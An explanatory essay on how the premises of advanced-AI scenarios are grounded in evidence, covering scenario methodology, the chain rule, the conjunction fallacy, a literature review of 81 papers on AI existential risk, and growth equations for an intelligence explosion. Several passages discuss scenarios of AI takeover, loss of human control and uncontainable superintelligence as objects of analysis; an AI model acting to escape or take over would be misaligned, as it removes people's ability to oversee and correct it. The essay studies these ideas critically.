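# Evidence and theory in the premises of scenarios about advanced AI

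## What is a scenario premise, and what does it mean to ground one in evidence?

A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, with its steps and their causes. Scenarios about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe what might happen as AI systems take over more of the work that people now do, including how soon this happens, who controls the systems, and how it affects wages and the balance of power between states. Every scenario takes some things as given without deriving them, and these are its premises. For instance, a scenario might assume that the computing power spent on AI will keep growing at its recent rate, or that no government will intervene. Some premises about AI are measured trends, others come from economic history or the study of earlier technologies, and some are supported by an argument but no data. The support for its premises limits what a scenario can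 claim, but readers often cannot see that support, because a well-told sequence of events reads much the same whether it started from a measurement or a guess.

### Scenarios, forecasts and models

Herman Kahn introduced the word "scenario" to the study of the future. At the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, he wrote hypothetical accounts of how a nuclear war might start and escalate. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, retell the story that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the label, an old Hollywood word for a screenplay, and that Kahn liked it because it emphasized storytelling more than forecasting. Pierre Wack described the use of scenarios in business in two 1985 articles, drawing on the oil company Shell's practice. Shell's planners kept probabilities out of their scenarios in the 1970s and 1980s. Assigning probabilities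 requires a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, which nobody has for the distant future. The tradition that grew from this work is called intuitive logics, and its practitioners judge a scenario by its plausibility.

Scholars in the field have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. To test this, Spaniol and Rowland searched the literature for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", kept the 77 of 405 results that were definitions, and counted the words in them. "Future" appeared 85 times, "possible" 26 times, "plausible" 19 times and "story" 18 times. "Probable" was not among the 26 most frequent terms, but its absence may not mean much, because they drew mainly on the intuitive logics tradition and excluded statements of what a scenario is not. In their synthesis, scenarios also come in sets, as alternatives to one another. A scenario presented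 on its own is easier to mistake for a forecast.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a range attached. "There is a 30 per cent chance that AI systems do most AI research by the end of 2029" is a forecast, and someone can score it in 2030. A scenario about the same event describes how it came about, and its author may give it a one-in-twenty chance or no probability at all. The two can overlap. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reports that scenarios are commonly divided by whether they answer what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. The first kind is close to a forecast in story form. Forecasts can also be used like scenarios. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked,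 advises officials to use forecasts about AI as defence planners use scenarios. Such planners prepare for an attack that they consider plausible and damaging, without waiting for everyone to agree on the odds.

A model is a set of equations or rules that turns inputs into outputs. Running it once with one set of inputs gives the outline of a scenario, and running it ten thousand times with inputs drawn from ranges gives something like a forecast. But a model cannot supply evidence for its own inputs. If someone enters growth in computing power of 40 per cent a year, the result is only as well supported as that figure, however many equations the model uses.

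Many of a scenario's premises belong to its baseline, the set of premises about starting conditions and the trends the author expects to continue. Baseline premises are easy to overlook because nobody feels the need to argue for them. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe something close to a baseline, which they call the "ghost scenario". This is the future that an organisation's current strategy already assumes, usually without anyone having written it down. At the Finnish food company Fazer, planners interviewed senior managers and listed 15 such assumptions, many of them about the supply of raw materials. At the British insurer Unum, executives largely expected current trends to continue, with AI moderately disrupting the job market. The planners at both firms had to identify these assumptions before they could build the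 scenarios that challenged a few of them.

### Possible, plausible and probable

*Standards of Futures Research* (Gerhold, Holtmannspötter and colleagues, 2022) sets out working rules for people who study the future. In it, Karlheinz Steinmüller defines "possible" and "probable". A possible future has to be free of contradiction and compatible with the economic, technical and social conditions that one expects to hold. A probable future, where numbers are meaningful, should have at least a 50 per cent chance and also be likelier than every alternative. Few detailed scenarios would meet this standard. If a group of experts gives one scenario a 40 per cent chance and each of the others less, that scenario is the most likely of the set but not probable.

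Plausibility lies between the two and is harder to define. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013) set out to separate it from probability, consistency and desirability. They call a scenario sufficiently plausible when it holds enough evidence for people to consider it "occurrable". They turned this definition into a list of indications to check and tried it on scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. The definition matters here because it makes evidence part of plausibility. On a looser definition, a story is plausible if it is coherent and a listener can believe it, so a good writer could make nearly anything plausible.

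Not everyone accepts that plausibility and probability are so distinct. In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014), Ramírez and Selin question distinctions that the field had accepted for decades and suggest that some of them have been unproductive, though they call their findings tentative. The old maxim is still in use, even by Ramírez, who later wrote with colleagues that a good scenario is "plausible, not probable".

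For judging AI scenarios, it is enough to define plausibility as the judgement that a scenario is coherent and fits what is known. This is a weaker claim than a probability. A story in which one named company automates its research in March 2029 can be plausible but very unlikely, because there are many other companies and months. Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller distinguish external validity, where facts and well-established theories support a claim about the future, from internal validity, where the reasoning is consistent and the method appropriate. A scenario can have high internal validity even when no facts or theories support its premises, so grounding those premises in evidence is a matter of external validity.

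### A ladder of support

Christian Neuhaus, another contributor to the handbook by Gerhold and colleagues, points out that empirical work reaches only as far as the present. Going from data to a statement about the future takes a separate step, and the assumptions behind that step cannot be tested in advance. So however good the data, a premise about the future that is "grounded in evidence" is never proven. It has more or less support, and the degrees of support can be arranged as a ladder, with the best at the top.

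1. Direct measurement: someone has measured the very thing that the premise is about. Only premises about the present and past can stand here, such as the amount of electricity that data centres used last year.
2. Extrapolated measurement: someone has measured the thing repeatedly, fitted a curve to the results and extended it forward.
3. Borrowed measurement: the data come from another domain. An author who assumes that firms will take up AI as fast as they took up personal computers has real data, but about computers.
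4. Expert judgement: people who know the subject have said what they expect.
5. Theory alone: there is an argument, an analogy or a model, and nobody has measured the quantities that decide how it comes out.
6. Bare stipulation: the author simply sets the premise, to see what follows.

Premises on the top two rungs are empirically grounded. So are premises that rest on measurements from another domain, if someone has shown that the two domains behave alike. Without that, the measurements provide only an analogy, and the premise is theoretical. A theoretical premise is supported by argument, analogy or a model whose key quantities have not been measured. Not every premise drawn from a theory is theoretical in this sense. A premise that follows from the theory of gravity is as safe as any, because physicists have measured the theory's constants. A premise with good evidence behind it is better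 called "well-supported" than "strong", because logicians use "strong" for a premise that claims more.

The order of the rungs is only rough. Extending a ten-year trend by one year is much safer than extending it by thirty, which is hardly better than guessing. An expert with a long record of correct forecasts may deserve more trust than a loose comparison with the steam engine. But AI forecasters mostly lack such a record so far because, as Sarma and colleagues note, the field does not have the resolved forecasts needed to check them. They also report that rewording a survey question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition of advanced AI stays the same. A survey directly measures only what experts think, and Neuhaus warns against presenting carefully collected opinions as a scientific description of the future without examining the assumptions behind them.

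Stipulating a premise without evidence is legitimate, and does harm only when readers mistake the premise for a finding. Steinmüller describes a project for the German research ministry on the country's forests up to 2100. The researchers reduced fourteen scenarios to three, which differed mainly in how heavily the state would regulate. They had no evidence about forestry law in 2100, but they didn't need any because they were comparing policies.

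### Grunwald's way of taking a future apart

Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has proposed a different sorting. He often uses energy scenarios as his example. Published scenarios for energy demand in 2050 have differed by factors of two to four, and the totals alone do not show how much of the gap comes from knowledge and how much from assumption. Grunwald's remedy is to take each scenario apart. *Present futures from Grunwald*, part of a master's thesis that translates his German article of 2009, lists four components:

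- present knowledge, which meets the accepted standards of some discipline;
- estimates of future developments, which are not knowledge themselves but which present knowledge can justify;
- ceteris paribus conditions (Latin for "other things being equal"), which assume that certain things carry on as usual and that nothing disruptive happens;
- ad hoc assumptions, which the author sets without any grounding in knowledge.

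In a German essay, Grunwald adds values and judgements of relevance to the mixture, and concludes that every picture of the future carries traces of the time when it was made. In his handbook chapter, he asks whether there are good arguments for each part of a scenario and for the way the author has combined the parts. He does not ask whether the scenario will come true, which nobody can check beforehand.

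The ladder and Grunwald's scheme agree at both ends, where direct measurement counts as knowledge and bare stipulation as an ad hoc assumption. Between them, the ladder makes finer distinctions. Grunwald would class extrapolated trends, borrowed data and the better kind of expert judgement all as estimates, although they can fail for different reasons. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether a premise based on theory alone is an estimate or an ad hoc assumption in his scheme.

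Grunwald's list includes ceteris paribus conditions, which the ladder lacks as a category. Such a condition can stand on any rung, since "business as usual" may have thirty years of data behind it or none. It differs from other premises in its role, which is to hold the background of the scenario constant. That role tends to make it easy to overlook, so authors state the premises that drive the story and forget this kind. Anyone who grades premises with the ladder alone will miss the unstated ones. It is safer to use Grunwald's list to find the premises before grading them.

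### One sentence taken apart

AI scenarios contain sentences such as "by 2029 AI systems do most AI research, and by 2032 economic growth has tripled." Identifying the assumptions behind such a sentence requires a few terms.

Compute means the computing resources used to build and run AI systems. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is the compute used in training multiplied by how much more efficiently algorithms now use it. As a hypothetical example, if a laboratory trains with four times as much compute as last year, and its algorithms need only a third as much to get the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent,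 measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, but definitions vary by source. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. A related term in expert surveys, high-level machine intelligence, is stricter and requires machines to outperform people at every task.

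The sentence also contains two ambiguous terms. "Most AI research" could mean most of the hours or most of the decisions. If "economic growth" means growth of the world economy, now roughly 3 per cent a year, tripling it means about 9 per cent, and the economy would double in eight years instead of twenty-three. Once these terms are defined, the sentence depends on at least these six premises.

| Premise | Rung on the ladder | Grunwald's component |
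|---|---|---|
| 1. Time horizons keep growing at their recent rate until 2029. | Extrapolated measurement | Estimate |
| 2. A system that can complete the test tasks can also do real research. | Borrowed measurement | Estimate |
| 3. Money, chips and electricity grow fast enough to train the systems and run them. | Extrapolated measurement | Estimate |
| 4. No law, war, accident or company decision interrupts the work. | Bare stipulation | Ceteris paribus condition |
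| 5. Automated research soon produces systems that can do most other paid work. | Theory alone | Estimate or ad hoc assumption |
| 6. Firms use those systems widely enough, and soon enough, for growth to triple by 2032. | Borrowed measurement for the pace of adoption, theory for the effect on growth | Estimate and ad hoc assumption |

Premises 1 and 3 have the best support. Sarma and colleagues, who are sceptical about much of AI forecasting, accept that trends in compute and investment have real predictive value. Premise 2 has weaker support. It rests on the same numbers as premise 1, but those numbers measure performance on test tasks, which have a clear goal and a scoring rule, and much research has neither. According to Sarma and colleagues, the leading benchmarks also often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too near the top to be distinguished,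 and test questions have leaked into the systems' training data.

Premise 4 does not appear in the sentence. It is a ceteris paribus condition, an assumption that other things stay the same, of the sort that authors forget to write down. An author could raise it to expert judgement by asking people who know how governments and companies behave. Premise 5 extends the scenario from the laboratory to the rest of the economy. It depends on how much further progress each increase in research effort produces as the easy discoveries run out, and nobody has yet observed this in a laboratory where AI systems do most of the research.

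Some of the evidence on premise 6 counts against it. Factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor. In a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, summarised by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The researchers evidently expected a long delay between machines being able to do the work and machines doing it throughout the economy, although 69 years is so long that the wording of the two questions may account for part of the gap. A premise's rung on the ladder records what kind of support it has, not whether that support is favourable, so an author who cites "historical data on adoption" for premise 6 still has to say what the data are.

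Sarma and colleagues distinguish three targets that discussions of AGI tend to treat as one: capability, deployment and the transformation of society. The sentence starts with AI systems at work inside a few laboratories and ends with a transformed economy, and the evidence for its later parts is weaker. An author who wanted to stay close to what has been measured would stop at 2029. Even there, the evidence for premise 2 could become stronger fairly soon. The laboratories can record how much of their own research AI systems do, and Sarma and colleagues urge them to build standard ways of tracking this share, because outsiders' estimates from indirect signs will be much less reliable.

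## Does a better-supported premise make a scenario more plausible?

A scenario can start from good measurements and still depend on a step supported only by theory, such as the earlier step from automated research to tripled growth. Better evidence for the early steps makes such a scenario easier to believe, but it barely changes the chance that the whole scenario comes true. Some critics of AI scenarios expect more from evidence. In *AI going rogue?*, published in *AI and Ethics*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) write that "the stronger the premises, the more convincing and plausible the constructed futures". They came to this view after reading 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

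### Eighty-one papers on AI out of control

Bareis and his co-authors wanted to know which concepts, time frames and tacit assumptions authors use to build futures in which people lose control of AI. Earlier reviews had catalogued such futures and traced the ideologies of the people who promote them, but in the trio's view had said little about their preconditions. They divided the problem into three research questions:

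1. How do the papers define AI, how do they connect it to existential risk, and what do they understand by risk?
2. How do they treat the timing, probability and plausibility of losing control?
3. Which material, institutional, economic and social background conditions do they discuss?

On 27 September 2024, three researchers searched the academic databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI". They found 74 records in Web of Science and 159 in Scopus, 233 in total. They removed 45 duplicates, then checked the abstracts of the remaining 188 and kept 110. At least two of the researchers read each of these papers against a shared coding sheet, and they dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria. They used only these databases because they expected the indexed journals to have checked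 the quality of the arguments.

Many of the 81 papers defined AI by comparison with people, using the Turing test, games such as chess and Go, or benchmarks. A considerable share defined uncontrollable AI by consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and tended to assume, without showing how, that machines would acquire these traits. Bareis and colleagues found that calculated probabilities and dates were very common. For example, Turchin put the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5 per cent, and Dung argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. The reviewers object that such numbers make guesses look objective and present their authors as "experts".

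The reviewers' most striking finding, in answer to their third question, is that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure or politics on which AI development depends. They name three exceptions. Thorstad disputes runaway growth, partly because of resource limits. Leggett compares uncontrollable AI to the capitalist economy and writes about the power of large technology companies. Singler examines the stories that people tell about an AI apocalypse. The article gives no number for "almost none", but anyone can count the papers using the reviewers' published *Full list of literature corpus* (2025).

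They also turned their results into a checklist for analysts, policymakers and academics who have to judge claims about AI and existential risk. The table gives shortened versions of some of the checklist's questions and adds what a reader can learn from the answers.

| Part of the checklist | Questions to ask | What the answers help to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Do games and benchmarks justify the claims of progress? Do the authors equate human and machine abilities? | Whether measurements from one domain carry over to another |
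| Speculative assumptions | Do the authors move from AI to AGI? What would prove that AGI had arrived? | Whether the premises are clear enough to test |
| Indicators of development | Do the authors expect linear, exponential or contingent growth? Do they treat the risk as something one can calculate? | How well trends support the premises about pace |
| Social and material setting | Do the authors raise ownership, infrastructure or regulation? Do they argue from theory and models alone? | Which premises are missing |
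| Speaker | Do the authors or their organisations gain from drawing attention to AI? | How carefully to check everything else |

The last row differs from the others. A company that sells AI may gain from stories about how powerful AI will become. That is a good reason to check the company's premises, but it does not make them false.

### Two meanings of "strong"

Bareis and colleagues use "strong" premises to mean well-supported ones. In the same passage they call for "robust" premises and for tying speculation back to empirical reality. Logicians, by contrast, call one statement stronger than another if it implies the other but is not implied by it. "Spending on AI chips will double every year until 2030" is stronger than "spending on AI chips will be higher in 2030 than it is today". Any future that fits the first statement also fits the second, so the first cannot be more probable. If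 "strong" meant claiming much, the reviewers' sentence would be wrong, because strong premises would make a scenario less likely to come true.

The two meanings are easy to confuse because an author can improve the support for a premise by claiming less. "AI will affect the job market by 2030" is very well supported but tells readers little. A scenario made of such statements would be hard to refute and of little use to a planner. When someone says that a scenario is now better supported, it is worth checking whether its author found new evidence or made the claim vaguer.

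The two meanings also conflict in the reviewers' advice. They complain that no paper started from limiting conditions such as the geopolitical contest over chips, financial bubbles, inflation, the costs of climate change or the concentration of AI infrastructure in a few hands. Some of these are facts about the present. Stating that the United States and China compete over chips does not make a scenario less likely, because they already do. But a scenario that runs to 2030 must also include how the contest goes. "The contest does not interrupt the supply of chips before 2030" is a further claim about the future that could turn out to be false.

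### What the chain rule allows

Probability theory gives an exact rule for combining premises. For a scenario with four premises A, B, C and D, the chain rule says:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

Each factor in the product is the probability of one premise, assuming that the earlier ones have come true. No factor can exceed 1, so the product cannot exceed the smallest factor. A scenario is also never more probable than its least probable premise.

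Take a hypothetical scenario in which companies keep increasing their spending on AI until 2029, chipmakers meet the demand, benchmark scores keep rising, and automated research then makes AI progress several times faster. Someone might assign a conditional probability of 0.95 to each of the first three premises, which extend measured trends, and 0.3 to the last, which rests on theory. The scenario then has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.26. If perfect evidence made the first three premises certain, the scenario's probability would rise only to 0.30. Raising only the last premise from 0.3 to 0.6 would bring it to about 0.51.

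Making a premise certain divides the scenario's probability by the probability the premise had before. If that was 0.95, the scenario's probability rises by about 5 per cent of its previous value. If it was 0.3, the scenario's probability more than triples. The best data for AI scenarios concern investment and computing power. Critics often already accept those premises, so better evidence for them would do little to make the scenarios more plausible to those critics.

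A new study should make an estimate more accurate, but nobody can expect in advance that it will make the scenario more probable. Suppose researchers plan a study of D, and a good result would raise its probability to 0.6 while a bad one would lower it to 0.15. If 0.3 is an honest estimate today, they must expect the good result one time in three, since a third of 0.6 plus two thirds of 0.15 is 0.3. The scenario's probability will become 0.51 or 0.13, and the average of these, weighted by their chances, is its current value of 0.26.

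Critics can misuse the chain rule too. Ten steps with a probability of 0.7 each give a product of less than 0.03, which makes the scenario look absurd. But this calculation treats the steps as independent, which they seldom are. If most of them depend on whether investment continues, the later ones become very likely once the first has happened. If the first step has a probability of 0.7 and each of the other nine has a probability of 0.98 given those before it, the product is 0.58. Anyone who divides a scenario into many steps has to estimate the probability of each one given the earlier ones.

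Bareis and colleagues wrote "plausible", not "probable", and evidence for A, B and C does make the scenario more plausible, since more of it now fits what is known. They are probably right about "convincing" as well. The danger is that three of the four premises in the example are nearly certain, so a reader who judges the scenario by most of its steps will think it likely, when it has about one chance in four.

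### Why added detail persuades

Each added detail lowers a scenario's probability or leaves it the same, yet readers often find the longer version more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call this error the conjunction fallacy, which is judging that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all.

To test it on forecasts, the two psychologists asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia in April 1982 to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Half considered a massive flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The other half considered an earthquake in California that caused a flood in which more than 1,000 people drowned. The first group's average estimate was 2.2 per cent and the second group's was 3.1 per cent, although a flood can have many causes besides an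 earthquake.

Professionals did no better. That July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 per cent on average. The other group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension at 0.47 per cent on average, more than three times as high.

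According to Tversky and Kahneman, a cause in the story leads people towards an easier question. They consider how likely a break in relations would be after an invasion, judge it quite likely, and do not reduce that figure enough for the chance that no invasion happens. An experiment about heart attacks supports this explanation. The researchers asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Age makes heart attacks more likely, and 58 per cent chose the second answer, which cannot be right. When the question instead paired one man's heart attack with the age of an unrelated man, the share of errors fell to 29 per cent.

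A scenario about AI is full of causal links. For example, a laboratory automates its research because a rival has done so, or a government steps in because someone has stolen a model. Each cause makes the next event feel natural. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggests that readers with a favourite futurist count the details in that person's predictions.

The forecasters in Istanbul have a decent defence. A commenter on *Burdensome Details*, another LessWrong post, points out that the group who read about Poland had learned of a way relations could break down that the other group may have overlooked. They could reasonably give a higher figure, and the other group's low estimates showed a lack of imagination. Since no forecaster saw both versions, none of them contradicted themselves. But this defence does not cover the heart attack question, where each student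 saw both answers side by side. The word "probable" does not explain every error either. In another experiment, 59 students imagined betting on a die with four green faces and two red ones, and 63 per cent preferred the sequence red-green-red-red-red-green to the same sequence without its last green, although the shorter one wins whenever the longer one does.

So detail can both inform and mislead readers. After finishing a detailed scenario, a reader can keep the information and avoid the error by re-estimating how likely the outcome is from any cause. If a flood caused by an earthquake has a 3.1 per cent chance, a flood from any cause has at least that chance.

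### From "if" to "then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, described a similar slide in arguments about nanotechnology. In 2007, ethicists were debating whether it would let people live forever or connect their brains to machines. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) complained that these debates relied on if-then sentences that began with a possible development and ended with a consequence that demanded immediate attention. By the end of the sentence, a remote possibility seemed inevitable. He called this a "foreshortening of the conditional", and Bareis and colleagues use the same phrase about scenarios of AI catastrophe.

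Nordmann's clearest example concerns immortality. If people could ever cure ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the cure amounts to murder. Nordmann accepts this conditional statement. But some enthusiasts shortened it to the claim that anyone who now doubts such research is complicit in murder, which leaves out whether the research can succeed. In terms of the chain rule, they had set the probability of the "if" to 1. Suppose that a technology has a 0.1 chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 0.9 chance of causing some harm. The chance that it arrives and causes the harm is 0.09, but a reader who forgets the "if" will take it to be 0.9.

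Basing a scenario on a measured trend does not by itself make it plausible. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words through electrodes in the brain. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. Assuming a "similar rate of progress", the minutes said, communication might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Both measurements were real, but "similar" could mean several things. At 150 words a minute and five letters a word, speech needs about 6,000 bits a minute. If the rate kept multiplying by 20 every four years, patients would have reached that speed around 2013. If it kept rising by the same number of bits each year, they would reach it around 2630. The data did not show which curve to use, or whether either would hold.

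Nordmann is less convincing on AI. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI is "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann takes Bostrom to be arguing that because nobody is certain, both outcomes are equally likely. That would be a bad inference, but Bostrom's point in the quoted sentence is more modest. A future without human-level AI also depends on premises, and their support needs checking in the same way. Someone who leaves AGI by 2050 out of a forecast because it is speculative has also dropped an "if", since the forecast now assumes, without saying so, that AGI won't arrive by then.

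Nordmann concedes that some extrapolations are reasonable, and suggests that one can recognise them by looking at the present, for example by checking whether someone is already funding research based on them. The automation of AI research would now pass this test. As Sarma and colleagues note, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it described the model as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself". But the test is weak, because funding shows that somebody is trying, and governments and companies have funded plenty of research that failed. Nordmann's comparison with climate change offers a stricter standard. There, he says, politicians and the public first satisfied themselves that the warming trend was real or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it instead of skipping ahead to the ethics of living under water.

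### Several routes to one outcome

A scenario with a 0.26 chance will probably not happen, but its outcome may be more likely, because it can also come about in other ways. Suppose an outcome has four separate routes, each with a probability of 0.10. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. If only one of them can happen, the chances add up to 0.40. An official who dismissed each scenario as unlikely would miss a risk of more than one in three.

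Tversky and Kahneman also warned that judging probabilities by means of scenarios favours an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. Scenarios can therefore lead people to overestimate the likelihood of the events in a vivid story and pay too little attention to an outcome with many dull causes.

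For AI, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two such routes.

In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event such as a takeover causes the harm. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* also describes an accumulative catastrophe, in which smaller harms from AI slowly wear down a society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The two routes need different premises. The slow route needs premises about how institutions weaken, which is the kind of social condition that Bareis and colleagues found missing from most of the papers they reviewed.

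Additional routes to an outcome add less to its probability when they share a premise. Suppose the four routes with a probability of 0.10 each all need the premise that AI systems can take over AI research, which has a probability of 0.3. Each route then has a one-in-three chance if the premise is true and no chance if it is false. If the routes are otherwise independent, the chance of the outcome is 0.3 × (1 − (2/3)⁴), or 0.24, compared with the earlier 0.34. Adding more routes that need this premise can never raise the chance above 0.30. A reader can judge a claim that "there are many ways this could happen" by looking for a premise that all the ways have in common.

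Spelling out the steps is also useful, even though every step adds a way to be wrong. "AI will transform everything" gives a critic nothing specific to disagree with. Two people who reject the four-premise scenario may find that one doubts that there will be enough chips and the other doubts that automated research will speed up progress, so different evidence would change their minds. Numbers help too, though Bareis and colleagues are right that a calculated probability can lend false authority to a guess. A reader who sees 0.3 beside a named premise can ask where it came from, which is harder to do with a word like "likely".

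### What the review left out

Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the two databases they searched, Scopus and Web of Science, do not contain every scientific view, and they suspect that critics publish elsewhere. Quantitative forecasts about AI are also mostly published elsewhere. According to Sarma and colleagues, work on forecasting AGI seldom appears in indexed journals and is mostly found on research organisations' blogs, discussion forums and prediction platforms and in independently published analyses. They name two influential examples, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model and Tom Davidson's model of how fast AI could take off. Such models project from trends in processing power and hardware investment, so they include at least some of the material conditions that Bareis and colleagues looked for. The database search probably missed most of this work. The finding that almost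 no paper states its background conditions therefore applies to one part of the academic literature up to September 2024, and does not show how AI forecasters in general work.

Even among the 81 papers, the reasons for not mentioning a condition can differ. Some arguments do not need the condition. For example, a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, which the reviewers cite, argues from the theory of computation that a superintelligence cannot be contained, and this kind of argument does not depend on who owns the data centres. Other authors may expect present conditions to last. They could say so in a sentence or two, as Sarma and colleagues do. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and technical improvement will continue, and they list what could end this: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation.

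A condition can hold even if a paper doesn't state it. If 81 papers fail to mention chips, their arguments are incomplete, but the omission doesn't affect the supply of chips. The reviewers therefore go too far when they conclude that these futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible paths that policymakers must treat as a priority.

Their advice to state the conditions is still sound, although it may have the opposite effect to the one they promise. Suppose whoever gave the four-premise scenario a probability of 0.26 assumed, without saying so, that no financial crash would cut off investment before 2029, and now puts the chance of avoiding such a crash at 0.8. If a crash would stop the scenario, its probability is 0.8 × 0.26, or about 0.21. Stating the condition would make the scenario better grounded but lower its estimated probability.

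## What do scenarios of runaway AI progress assume, and can it be measured?

The least certain premise in the four-premise scenario was that automated research would make AI progress several times faster. The most ambitious version of this premise is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Many scenarios rely on it, including AI 2027. For about fifty years, its supporters had an argument for it but no data. Economists and AI researchers have since tried to measure the quantities that determine whether the loop would speed up or die down. Some of their estimates imply that it would speed up, and others that it would die down.

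### The argument from Good to Bostrom

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, credits this passage with introducing the idea to philosophers. Good gave a reason to expect better designers, but he gave no reason to be certain that an explosion would follow. Better designers can still make slower progress if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

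Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", took up this gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked what returns an AI system would get from using its ability to improve itself, meaning how much more ability it would gain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed a similar question with a formula that sets the rate of change in a system's intelligence equal to the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Thorstad reports that in one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom had measured the returns in AI research.

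Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. AI systems will become able to do all the work of AI research, and developers will be able to run many copies of them.
2. The improvements they find will make them better or cheaper researchers, so research effort will rise as the software improves.
3. Research effort will rise fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.
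4. Nothing else that research needs, such as chips for experiments, will hold up progress.
5. All this will continue until AI has left human abilities far behind.

Good's argument covers only premises 1 and 2. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that some authors treat fully automating AI research as enough for progress to accelerate by itself. In the paper's models, progress can still slow down because ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

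Premise 1 also requires AI to become more capable, not just cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways software can improve. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the research that AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Research needs both the tasks AI can do and those only people can do, so a laboratory with a million AI programmers but nobody to choose the experiments would gain little from adding more.

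### The growth equation

Let A stand for the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed set of chips can do when running it. Let R stand for research effort. A standard model of research then gives:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant k sets the starting speed. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps, and is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a β of 0.5, for example, software that is four times better improves at half the rate for the same effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an equation of this form for technology in general.

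While people do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Now suppose that AI systems do all of it and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research, so R is proportional to A. In units where the two are equal, the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up only if λ exceeds β. If β is larger, growth slows down even though AI does all the research.

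As an example, let A start at 1 with a growth rate of 1 a year. If that rate stayed constant, the software level would multiply by about 2.7 every year. This is close to recent progress, as Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. The level after t years is (1 − d × t)^(−1/d), where d = λ − β.

| Years | Software level if λ − β = +0.1 | If λ = β | If λ − β = −0.1 |
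|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 148 | 58 |
| 9 | 10 billion | 8,100 | 613 |
| 10 | Infinite | 22,000 | 1,024 |

The scenario depends on whether λ is larger than β, even if the difference is small. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the software level becomes infinite after ten years. If the two values are swapped, the growth rate halves over the same period. Early observations would hardly help to distinguish the two cases, because the software levels differ by only about 11 per cent after one year, and published estimates of algorithmic progress disagree by far more than that.

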